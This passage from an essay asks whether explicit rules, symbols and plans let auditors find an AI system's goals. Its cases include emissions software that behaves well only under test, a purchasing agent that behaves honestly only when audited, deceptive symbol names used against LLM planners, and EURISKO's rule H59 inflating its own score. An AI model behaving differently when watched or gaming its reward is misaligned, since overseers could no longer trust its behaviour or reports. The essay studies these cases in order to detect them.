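When software learns the symbols, there may be no such author. Anyone who adds a label after training has to guess what the symbol does, and the label records that guess. This is a harder problem than finding time to write the labels. A commenter on Wentworth's post said that nobody would have time to write a billion of them for a large learned network, but at ten seconds each they would take about 1,400 person-years, which is less than went into Cyc.

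Software can also supply the names. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) cites a system that learned from a large body of code to predict variable names with 62% accuracy. The surrounding code therefore contains a lot of information about names, but software can also produce a plausible name just because similar code usually has one. A language model that wrote the purchasing agent's rules might choose "total price" because such rules normally include one, whether or not this price included delivery.

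If a language model also follows the rules, renaming symbols can change what the system does. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the relations in a set of block-stacking problems without changing the solutions. The share of problems for which a language model produced a valid plan fell from 67.5% to 40%. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), one language model invents deceptive names to make planning harder for another, though a symbolic solver could still solve the tasks. One AI's choice of names could therefore mislead an AI auditor that relies on them, much as it could mislead a human auditor.

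One precaution is to hide the names and have someone else supply new ones. Participants in the 2024 naming study replaced meaningless variable names in code with meaningful ones. An auditor could have someone do the same with the purchasing rules, then compare the new names with the originals. People rarely pick the same word, so the auditor would have to compare meanings. But if the new name for "total price" were "price before delivery", the auditor would know to check whether the total includes delivery.

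## Can a program pursue a goal that is written nowhere in it?

The designer of a chess program once complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, since opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but it contained nothing like the statement "I should get my queen out early." The philosopher Daniel Dennett told this story in a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, which argues that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head.

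An auditor who distrusts a symbol's name can rename the symbol and study how the program uses it. That doesn't help in the queen example, because there is no symbol to rename. The program has at most a tacit goal, one that fits and predicts its behaviour but isn't stored anywhere in it as a statement.

### How the queen gets out

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked what might be happening inside such a program. He began by separating the program's text from what it writes into its memory as it runs. Suppose it has this rule:

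`IF condition C holds THEN adopt the goal: bring out the highest-rated piece`

If C usually holds early in the game, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the program will regularly store the goal of bringing out the queen. Someone who read only the rules could easily miss this, but a log of the program's memory would show it. Cummins found this case boring but all too likely to be the real one. He then described three ways the queen could come out early without the program ever storing such a goal.

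The order in which a program does things can reflect information or a goal that is written nowhere in it. Cummins describes a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors in a circuit only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, even if the program hasn't recorded this anywhere. MYCIN's plan for diagnosing infections was unstated in a similar way. A chess program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and move on to higher ones only if it finds no acceptable move. If its designers wrote the scoring with the later stages of the game in mind, it might reward aggressive moves. Pawns and knights can rarely attack much in the opening, so the program would reject their moves and soon get to the queen.

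The cause may also lie partly outside the program. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" lead to a particular house, but nobody could work out the address from them without a map or making the trip. Similarly, a chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them in much the same way each time, and the program can then protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal.

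Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins says that even this program doesn't believe it should deploy its queen, and that the belief was the programmer's. The program carries out the instruction but can't reason about it or weigh evidence against it, and in that respect it is like a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it.

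An auditor would rank these cases differently from a philosopher. The instruction is the easiest for an auditor, because anyone who reads the program will find it, whether or not the program "believes" it. An auditor could find the effect of the order of steps by working through the rules, as Clancey did with MYCIN's. But someone who didn't know how good opponents play couldn't find the effect of the poor tactics by reading the program.

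### Should this count as a goal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out how Fodor's supporters answer Dennett. They distinguish the rules a system follows from the data those rules work on. Some rules have to be built in, because no computer can store an explicit statement of every rule it follows. But the data must be explicit, because the rules can't operate on something that isn't there. A chess program does store the positions of its pieces, so a habit that emerges from its rules doesn't count against Fodor's theory.

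Fodor also held that a belief or desire explains behaviour only if the system explicitly represents its content and that representation helps to cause the behaviour. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this view, saying that the chess program wants its queen out is loose talk, rather like calling any thirst-quenching liquid water. The requirement usefully rules out silly cases, such as saying that the planets know Kepler's laws, or are trying to follow them, just because they move as the laws describe.

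Chandler tries to exclude the planets by appealing to function instead. Roughly, an organism tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of producing that outcome and none of its internal states has the function of triggering that trait. For example, some fungi strangle roundworms that rub against them. They have no stored desire to eat worms, but the strangling has a function, while a planet's motion does not.

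This makes a program's tacit desires depend on its history. Chandler counts early queen deployment as a tacit desire because he assumes the program was designed to produce it. In Cummins's example about aggressive moves, however, early queen deployment is a side effect that nobody wanted. Two programs could have identical code, but only the one whose designer intended the early deployment would have the desire.

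Ward and colleagues' test gives a more practical answer. It checks whether an agent would still act the same way if it were going to get the outcome anyway. If the game started with the queen already out, a program whose only goal was to have its queen out would have no further reason to move it. The program that favors aggressive moves would keep moving the queen whenever its other pieces had no aggressive moves. So its goal is aggression, and bringing the queen out early is a by-product.

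Fodor's requirement would make it much easier to claim that explicit representation reveals goals, because anything a reader couldn't find stored in the system would by definition not be a goal. But it wouldn't change how the systems behave. The chess program would still bring its queen out early, and the purchasing agent would still lose the company money by overpaying supplier B.

### A purchasing agent that rounds

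Suppose the purchasing agent has three rules:

`ROUND each quote to the nearest 10`
`ORDER from the supplier with the lowest rounded quote`
`IF suppliers tie THEN order from the one listed first`

Supplier A quotes $86 and supplier B quotes $94. Both quotes round to $90, so the agent treats them as a tie and orders from B, which comes first in the list of suppliers. It pays $8 more than it needed to.

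We can estimate how much this favours B by assuming that both firms quote in whole dollars, that quotes ending in 5 round up, and that each firm's quote is equally likely to be anything from $85 to $94. That gives 100 possible pairs of quotes. B wins all of them, even though A is cheaper in 45, by an average of $3.67. A never wins when B is cheaper, because B's rounded quote can't then be higher than A's.

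No rule mentions favouring B, and each has an innocent purpose. Rounding stops the agent from changing suppliers to save a dollar, and ties have to go to somebody. The same three rules fit several quite different stories:

- Someone typed in the suppliers in the order they signed up, and nobody thought about ties.
- A manager with a friend at B suggested the rounding, knowing that B was at the top of the list.
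- The rules began as an accident, but B's sales staff noticed that they kept winning at $94 and stopped offering lower prices.

In the story about the sales staff, the aim of overcharging belongs to B, much as the aim of drawing out the queen belonged to the opponent in Cummins's example.

This system meets all four conditions for being inspectable. It is readable, grounded and complete, and anyone can work out its consequences by hand. An auditor can therefore learn how it favours B and by how much. They can also be fairly sure that the agent itself isn't trying to enrich B, because it would still give ties to the first supplier on the list even if B bought A and so profited from every order.

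But they can't learn from the rules whether a person intended the favouritism. They would need other evidence, such as a record of who added the rounding and when, or the manager's emails. They could also test for intent by putting A at the top of the list and seeing whether anyone moves it back.

The company can fix the problem by comparing exact prices, whether or not the rounding was deliberate. The motive matters more for what the auditor does next. If the rounding was an accident, the rest of the system probably deserves an ordinary review, but if someone planned it, they may have planned other things too.

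### Cars that behaved well on rollers

Regulators in the United States and Europe test a new car's emissions on rollers, which let its wheels turn while it stays in place. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so the manufacturer knows what a test looks like. The first sign of a problem came from measurements on the road, where some diesel cars produced far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of evading its tests. In some cases the emissions were up to 40 times the legal limit.

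Road measurements could show that the cars behaved differently, but not how or why. To find that out, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, studied the software in the cars' engine controllers. They got copies from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The software worked roughly like this:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks some temperatures and the air pressure. If these are within certain limits, as they usually are, it treats the drive as a test.
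2. It tracks how far the car has gone and how long it has taken, and compares this with several pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that would fit a particular driving schedule at each moment.
3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair of curves, the software switches to different engine settings.

In a few versions from December 2014, turning the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second also helped rule out a test. By then, California's regulators had begun to investigate Volkswagen's emissions.

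The switch affected, among other things, how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating more of it reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although it had to last 120,000. This suggests a motive, but the evidence for it comes from the complaint rather than the code.

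None of these steps contains the goal of passing the test and polluting on the road. The condition the software checks for has a German name meaning "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer is the carmaker. The name may once have been accurate, since the earliest documented versions that Contag and colleagues found, from 2005, affected only fuel injection and had no driving curves.

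Even so, the code is much stronger evidence of design than the purchasing agent's rounding. Several of the curves follow official emissions tests too closely to be accidental. A reader could see this only by comparing the curves with the published tests, which aren't in the software.

Contag and colleagues then automated the comparison. Their program ignored names, looked for code that checked a distance against two curves at the same time, and matched those curves to known tests. They ran it on 963 firmware images (copies of the controller software). It finished analysing 924 of them, taking under two minutes each on average, and flagged 406 as containing a possible defeat device (the legal term for such a mechanism). At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of these. In the other 73, the curves had values no drive could match, so the check had no effect.

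An auditor therefore had to read both the software, which Bosch wrote, and the settings, which carmakers adjusted for each model. According to UC San Diego's news release about the study, carmakers enabled the code by entering specific parameters.

The search worked because the researchers already knew what Volkswagen's device looked like. It couldn't have found the one they identified by hand in the Fiat 500X, which used a timer instead of curves. From 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test, the car cleaned its nitrogen-oxide trap less often. The logic alone would have left the purpose in doubt, because a timer could easily have a legitimate use. The purpose was clear from the names of the two modes in Bosch's documentation, "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving".

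An older case is closer to the rounding example. In some Cadillacs from the early 1990s, General Motors' software supplied the engine with more fuel when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limit. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so they missed the excess. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. The software's rule for adding fuel would look the same whether its author had forgotten about the test or was relying on it to miss the extra emissions.

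### Looking for stored goals in neural networks

People who study neural networks often look for stored items too. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into a large number of "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, criticises the assumption that everything a network does can be described in terms of such features, each with one meaning that a person can understand. He thinks this assumption guides much of the work, often unstated. If the assumption were true, inspectors could judge a network's safety by listing all its features and checking whether any were dangerous.

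Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, but the views in it are his own. He draws on Dennett to argue that a network can know or pursue something without having a feature for it. A chess player might look up a stored rule about how knights move, but something still has to apply the rule. If that always took another stored rule, the player would never move. So some mechanism must do the right thing without looking up a rule, which is also what Fodor's supporters say about built-in rules.

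Smith's most persuasive example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess partly by searching through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results on average. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but it may not represent the reason anywhere. Bacteria are a more extreme case. They have many separate behaviours that together spread their genes effectively, but nothing inside them represents that aim.

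Smith compares the hope of listing every feature to old-fashioned symbolic AI, except that researchers now find and label the if-statements inside a trained network instead of writing them by hand. The comparison is a little unfair to the tools, since a feature that someone finds is still evidence. Smith accepts this, and grants that looking for explicit representations may work perfectly well if researchers want examples of worrying behaviour. He objects to treating a list of features as a guarantee that the network contains nothing else.

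Readers of Smith's essay mostly agreed with him. One had become more inclined to think that agents represent their goals tacitly, which would make them much harder to interpret. This reader also pointed out that existing methods can't distinguish a network that doesn't work through features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith thought it would count against the hypothesis if researchers found a mechanism with a clear function that was hard to describe in terms of features. He admitted that he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so AlphaZero shows what is possible rather than what language models do. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. By then he thought the field had largely moved away from it, though he still found sparse autoencoders useful for exploration.

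Interpretability doesn't require finding a stored goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that a system can have goals and beliefs in a useful sense without being built around sentence-like representations of them. Even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. On one common account, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Researchers could try to infer such goals from everything they know about a network, including what it would do in other circumstances. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which software would keep a running list of a system's goals and beliefs, and expects this to take decades.

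He doubts that existing tools are enough. A network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it isn't obvious that sparse autoencoders capture goals. What a system's states represent may also depend on its surroundings, in which case inspectors would need to know about those too, as they would with Cummins's driving directions.

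The emissions cases suggest that a hidden goal can't be entirely tacit if the system behaves well only when someone is testing it, because the system must then respond to some difference between tests and ordinary use. Volkswagen's software used distance and time, the Fiat's used a clock, and the Cadillac's used the air conditioning. An inspector can look for each of these, though none is a stored goal. If the purchasing agent buys honestly only in March, when the auditors sample its orders, some part of it must depend on the date or on something that changes with the date. This kind of search would miss the rounding rules, because they favour B all year round.

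## Can the intentions of agents built on explicit goals be checked?

Nobody designed the chess program to store a goal about its queen, so unsurprisingly, inspectors can't find one. BDI agents are a fairer test because they store beliefs, desires and intentions separately and consult them to choose what to do. If explicit representation makes any system's intentions inspectable, it should do so for these agents.

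### An agent that goes home

The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work in the 1980s distinguished intending from wanting. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that he treated people as planners. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), commitment to a plan appeals to engineers because an agent that keeps its intentions while conditions hold doesn't replan after every small disturbance, which makes it easier to predict. For example, a buyer who has decided to order from supplier A doesn't reconsider with every e-mail, but does if A goes bankrupt.

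Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave beliefs, goals and intentions exact meanings in a formal logic. Their model built on the Procedural Reasoning System, which *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) describes as one of the earliest working programs of this kind. In practice, a BDI program is mostly a library of plans and a loop that chooses among them. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, illustrate this with an agent that has three plans for getting home:

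| Plan | Usable when | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A train is imminent | Walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, walk home |
| B | It isn't raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C | Always | Walk to the bus stop, check that buses are running, catch one, walk home |

Suppose it is raining and a train is due. One cycle goes like this:

1. An event arrives: "achieve goal go-home".
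2. The program looks up the plans that handle this event and finds all three.
3. It compares each plan's condition with its beliefs. The rain rules out B, which leaves A and C.
4. It picks one of these, say A, and that plan becomes its intention.
5. It carries out the steps in order, starting with the walk to the station.

If the train is late, plan A fails and the program looks again at the plans it hasn't tried. It is still raining, so the program takes the bus. If there is a bus strike but the rain has stopped, the program goes by bicycle.

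An auditor could pause this agent at any moment and read its goal, its plan and the step it has reached. But Winikoff and Cranefield note that BDI platforms differ in how an agent picks among usable plans, so someone who read only the table couldn't tell whether the agent prefers trains to buses. If the plans were "order from A" and "order from B", that preference would be what the auditor wanted to know.

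### Proving what a robot will try to do

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster argue in *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013) that engineers can prove what an agent chooses or intends, even when they can't prove what effect its actions will have. Nobody has a perfect model of the world, so a proof that a rescue robot always frees trapped people would depend on guesses about how the rubble will behave. But the robot's decisions depend only on its program and the information it receives.

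Roughly, Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to prove that an agent never intends an aim it believes would lead to something bad. They compare this to how we judge people. Someone who makes the safest choice they can with the information they have has behaved safely, even if the information was wrong. They point out that safety arguments for aircraft usually assume the pilot means well, whereas engineers can examine a program's intentions in detail.

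Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give an example with two robots, one that searches collapsed buildings and one that lifts rubble. The lifting robot's program has six short plans. When it learns that a person is trapped somewhere, it adopts the goal of freeing them. It drives there, lifts rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear, lifts the person out, and records that the person is free. Slightly reworded, the property they proved is:

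`IF the robot believes a person is at (x, y)`
`THEN eventually it intends to free them or believes they are free`

They used model checking, in which software explores everything a program could do:

1. The researchers read the program to find out what information could reach it, such as messages and sensor reports.
2. A model checker called AJPF ran the robot's actual program. Whenever the program asked for information, the checker split the run into branches, one for each answer it might get.
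3. On every branch, the checker tested whether the property held. If it had failed anywhere, the checker would have returned that run as a counterexample.

They could not prove that the robot would free anyone, because its sensors might never report that the rubble was clear. They could prove a weaker result by assuming that once the robot intends to free someone, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear. Readers can see that assumption and decide whether to accept it.

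This is the best evidence so far that explicit goals help. If the purchasing agent buys honestly only in March, when auditors sample its orders, sampling won't catch it. A model checker that varied the date would test every month, and the agent couldn't behave differently for the checker. Auditors could also list every goal in the program's plans. A goal of enriching B would either be on that list or be tacit.

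However, "intends" has a narrow meaning in these proofs. The robot intends to free someone if "free the person" is among its goals and it has selected a plan for it. The plan doesn't have to be any good, so a robot whose only plan for freeing people was to record that they were already free would also count as intending to free them. An auditor would therefore also need to prove things about the robot's actions, for example that it never records a person as free unless it has lifted them out.

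The proofs also take the agent's beliefs as given. A proof that the purchasing agent never knowingly pays B more than A would charge still holds if the agent doesn't know about B's delivery charge. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would call this agent "innocent", and they treat the accuracy of its beliefs as a separate question. That verdict is fair to the agent, but a manager who wanted to favour B could leave the agent's plans unchanged and tamper with the software that supplies the prices.

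### Twelve hours for one convoy

Dennis and colleagues also checked a program that steers satellites into formation. Unlike the robots, it wasn't written to make checking easy, and engineers had already tested it in simulation and on physical test models. Its decision-making code runs to at least 58 lines. These are three of the results, all from a laptop:

| What could break | What they proved | States explored | Time |
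|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster | The same, if the thruster can be repaired | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of three thrusters | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |

The first two results also assume that the satellite's planning and manoeuvres succeed, and the third assumes that its planning succeeds. The researchers wanted to prove the second result for all three thrusters, but the problem became too large to set up in a reasonable time.

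The checking found errors that testing had missed. For example, the program had no plan for a thruster that broke again just after being repaired. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes another error, in which a satellite that was ordered to move elsewhere while recovering from a fuel leak could end up trying to go to two places at once. The researchers found this error when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back on its path.

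Kamali, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to convoys in which a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically (*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, 2016). They proved, among other properties, that a vehicle trying to join never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. The code that handles joining is about 30 lines long. Checking the vehicle's program took around 12 hours.

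Checking a whole convoy this way was infeasible. Kamali and colleagues instead built a simplified model of a leader and three followers by hand, leaving out beliefs and intentions, and used a different tool to check its timing in under three seconds. They also had to omit two emergency procedures that people would particularly want to check, because AJPF couldn't verify any property of the vehicle's program with them included. One kept the convoy safe during a recoverable communication delay, and the other broke it up if the delay was unrecoverable.

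Researchers have since reduced the effort that verification takes. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) reused the convoy program with minor changes and didn't have to prove the earlier properties again. Others have developed model checking for more agent languages, as in *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents for dangerous sites, largely because AJPF checks the code the agent will run, and does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It also suggests translating the proven properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether they are the right ones. All of this work relies on people having written the plans in advance, rather than a language model writing them as it goes.

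### Six trillion ways to succeed

Each plan in a BDI program can be easy to read even when nobody could list everything the plans might do together. Winikoff and Cranefield worked out how many paths such a program can take. In their simplest example, every goal has two plans and every plan has two subgoals, except at the bottom level, where each plan is a single action.

With one level of goals, the top goal can succeed in two ways, one for each plan. With two levels, each plan has two subgoals that can each succeed in two ways, so each plan can succeed in 2 × 2 = 4 ways and the top goal, which has two plans, in 8. With three levels, each subgoal can succeed in 8 ways, so the total is 2 × 8 × 8 = 128. In general, if each goal has *j* plans, each plan has *k* subgoals (more than one) and there are *d* levels, the number of ways to succeed is *j* to the power (*k*^*d* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

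These figures assume that the agent gives up as soon as anything fails. The agent that goes home tries another plan instead, as most BDI agents do. With one level of goals, this adds two more ways to succeed: the first plan fails and the second works, or the second fails and the first works. The effect grows quickly with each level:

| Levels of goals | Successful paths if the agent gives up | Successful paths if it tries other plans |
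|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | about 6.33 trillion |

The three-level program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, which someone could read in an afternoon, but it can fail in about 18 trillion ways. At a million tests a second, trying every path, whether it succeeds or fails, would take about nine months.

Trying other plans when one fails makes an agent more dependable, but it also makes its behaviour much harder to survey. In a larger example, with three levels of goals, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, Winikoff and Cranefield gave each action a 5% chance of failing. An agent that gave up after a failure missed its main goal 72% of the time, while one that tried other plans missed it less than 1% of the time.

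The totals include many unlikely paths. The two-level program has 2,946 paths, counting failures, and only 426 of them involve two or fewer failed actions. Real programs are also less regular than these examples, as Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledge. On the other hand, they counted only which steps the program takes, so the same path would count once whether the purchasing agent paid $86 or $94.

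Testers rarely try every path through any program, so a common minimum standard is to take every branch at least once. Winikoff (2016), in *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, calculated that the three-level program needs only 78 tests to meet this standard. A program with 259 goals and 518 plans needs 808 tests, although the number of paths through it has 158 digits.

That makes testing feasible, but Winikoff warns that an agent's behaviour may depend on what has already happened to it, and that tests of separate branches can miss this. Suppose the purchasing agent overpays B only when A's website fails, then a third supplier's website fails, and then A's comes back. A set of tests could include each of these events but never in that order.

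A tester also needs to know what counts as correct. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic-control agent that turns every light at a junction green. The plan succeeds because the agent carried out every step and achieved its goal. So a record of which goals an agent achieved doesn't show whether those goals were the right ones.

A model checker can handle more paths than testing can, because it doesn't have to repeat work when two paths lead to the same state. But Winikoff and Cranefield thought in 2014 that formal methods for agents weren't ready for real-world use. AI may change this, because proofs like Claude's for open-source libraries don't require checking cases one at a time, and so might avoid the growth in cases that AJPF couldn't handle.

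### The fighter pilot who had to work out why

People who use an agent may just want to ask why it did something. Designers of simulated soldiers and pilots took this seriously early on, because military trainers wanted to know whether the simulated forces behaved as people would.

TacAir-Soar was a rule-based program that flew simulated fighter aircraft. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical mission. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes Debrief, an addition to the program that answered questions after the mission. Debrief recorded the pilot program's beliefs at each important decision and later worked out the reasons by experiment. Johnson shared Clancey's doubts about explaining a decision by listing the rules that fired, and Debrief kept no such list.

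Suppose a user asked why the pilot had started using its weapons against an unknown aircraft. Debrief would:

1. recall the pilot's situation at that moment;
2. run the decision again, cut off from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot would still choose to use its weapons;
3. remove one fact about the situation and run the decision again;
4. count that fact as a reason if the pilot now chose something else, then repeat this for the other facts.

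Debrief reran the weapons decision seven times with facts removed. The reasons it reported included that the pilot had chosen its path of approach and that the rules of engagement allowed it to attack. The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules allowed this, and learn that electronic identification had shown the aircraft to be hostile and a surveillance plane had confirmed it. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in a slightly different situation.

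These explanations have an advantage over SRI's hand-written ones in Project Halo because they come from running the program that made the decision. But they are reconstructions. Although TacAir-Soar consisted entirely of explicit rules, it had not recorded its reasons in a form that a pilot could use.

The method can also miss reasons. Johnson reports that Debrief might miss a reason that depended on something being absent, such as a warning that never came, unless programmers had explicitly recorded the absence. Removing one fact at a time would also fail when either of two facts was enough to produce the decision. Suppose the purchasing agent orders from B whenever B is cheapest, and also whenever a manager has marked B as preferred. If both are true, removing either fact leaves the order with B, so neither would count as a reason. Favouritism would therefore be hardest to detect when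 B was also cheapest.

Johnson tried the explanations on fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve, who found them extremely helpful for judging whether the simulated pilot was behaving properly. The pilots often wanted to question the beliefs mentioned in an explanation, so Johnson added a way to do that. The evaluation was informal, intended to guide development, and didn't measure how many faults the pilots caught.

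Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described a simpler approach. Full Spectrum Command was a computer game that trained US Army captains to command about 120 simulated soldiers. It logged thousands of events in each mission. Afterwards, the trainee could replay the battle, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, such as "What is the platoon's mission?" The program answered by filling in a prepared sentence with data from the log, for example that 2nd platoon's mission was to clear a building by securing its perimeter and then assaulting it.

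The system couldn't explain why the platoon should secure the perimeter first because its task descriptions, like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, left out the reason. Van Lent and colleagues proposed much the same remedy as Swartout, which was to have software derive the behaviour from basic principles.

Early versions of the game also answered questions about smaller groups of soldiers, the squads and fire teams. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep trainees focused on platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. According to van Lent and colleagues, people couldn't see these departures from doctrine by watching the soldiers. An auditor would therefore do better to ask for the log itself than to rely on a menu of questions chosen by the developers.

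## Do rules stay readable when the system learns them itself?

People wrote nearly all the rules and plans described so far by hand, which limits how many subjects such systems can cover. After four decades of this work, Cyc still covers far fewer subjects than a language model can discuss. If readable knowledge is to reveal the goals of capable AI systems, software will have to learn most of that knowledge, and in a form people can read.

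### Rule H59

Before he started Cyc, Doug Lenat built EURISKO, a program that looked for new ideas in subjects such as mathematics, chip design and war games. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, as records with labelled slots, so heuristics could also modify heuristics. Each record had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with how useful the record had proved, and a slot naming the person or heuristic that had created it.

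One of the first heuristics EURISKO made for itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that he and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but couldn't at first understand what it was doing so well. When they monitored it as it ran, they saw that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson reports that Lenat noticed H59 because its Worth kept rising, and that it did nothing else useful.

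Lenat doesn't print H59, but its effect would fit on one line:

`IF a new conjecture has high Worth THEN add H59 to its discoverers`

Anyone can read that line, but it looks like harmless record-keeping unless the reader also knows that other parts of EURISKO rewarded discoverers. That may be why examining the rule didn't explain its success.

The explicit format still helped. The researchers could look up every heuristic's score, so they knew which one to watch, and after watching it they could say exactly what was wrong. They were also lucky that the score was so extreme, because a rule wrongly credited with one discovery in ten would have been much harder to notice.

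Nothing in H59, as Lenat describes it, represented the aim of getting a high score. EURISKO made new rules by altering old ones and favoured those with high Worth, so a rule that happened to raise its own Worth would be favoured. The aim was tacit, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote its own rules and scored each rule by the savings on orders credited to that rule. A rule that entered its own number on other rules' cheapest orders would soon have the highest score. An auditor looking for favouritism could easily miss it, because it wouldn't mention any supplier.

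Such problems were hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguards Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't change it. Another learned heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Who kept EURISKO's rules readable?

Most of the learned rules that Lenat quotes are clear. One example is that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it's usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. However, EURISKO had a lot of help producing rules like that.

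In early versions, the condition or action of a heuristic could run to more than a page of code, and altering it almost always ruined it. Lenat gradually split these blocks into many specialised slots, such as one for what a rule prints when it finishes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and alterations began to produce sensible rules. Lenat made the change to help the program, but the shorter pieces are also much easier for a person to read.

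Lenat also chose which rules EURISKO kept. The program designed fleets for Traveller, a spaceship war game, and won national tournaments with them in 1981 and 1982. While it was developing those fleets, Lenat went through its results every morning, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding "those he understood and liked". The rules that remained are therefore weak evidence that a program left to itself would produce readable ones.

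EURISKO also needed people's help naming new concepts. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, says that large blocks of its code were devoted to this task, but most of the names it produced were dull combinations of old ones, and the program often had to ask a person for something more evocative.

Even a clear and correct rule could give a reader the wrong idea of why it worked. In EURISKO's simulated battles, ships with energy guns kept losing, mainly because the other side could afford enough armour to be immune to them. EURISKO instead produced the rule that a weapon which can't hit anything at one range probably isn't worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was good advice, but it didn't explain why the energy guns failed.

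Many details of the fleets made no sense without the rulebook. For example, EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101. The design showed the number but not the reason for it, which was a loophole in the game's rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so the first hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship.

### Rules that leave out their own reasons

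Soar, the system behind the simulated fighter pilot, learns rules in a more controlled way. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it makes that choice a subgoal. If it finds an answer, it traces which facts about the situation the answer depended on and stores a new rule that leads directly from those facts to the answer.

Suppose the purchasing agent worked like this and couldn't choose between suppliers A and B one December. It might apply one rule saying that A delivers late in December and another saying that lateness costs more than A's discount saves. It would order from B and store something like this:

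`IF it is December AND the choice is between A and B THEN order from B`

The new rule uses the same vocabulary as the old ones, so it is just as readable. But it doesn't include the reason, late deliveries, because the agent reasoned about them inside the subgoal. MYCIN's tetracycline rule had the same gap, although in that case a person had left the reason out. If A became punctual and someone deleted the rule about its delays, the agent would still follow the learned rule and send every December order to B. An auditor would need a record of how the agent had derived each rule, like the one Swartout's automatic programmer kept.

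### Programs that build their own vocabulary

Soar's learned rules reuse existing concepts. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that also invents new ones. It learns to write short programs from examples of what they should do, repeating three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of problems, such as putting lists of numbers in order.
2. It looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds them to its library as new functions.
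3. It trains a neural network, on both solved and made-up problems, to guess which functions a new problem will need. This speeds up the next search.

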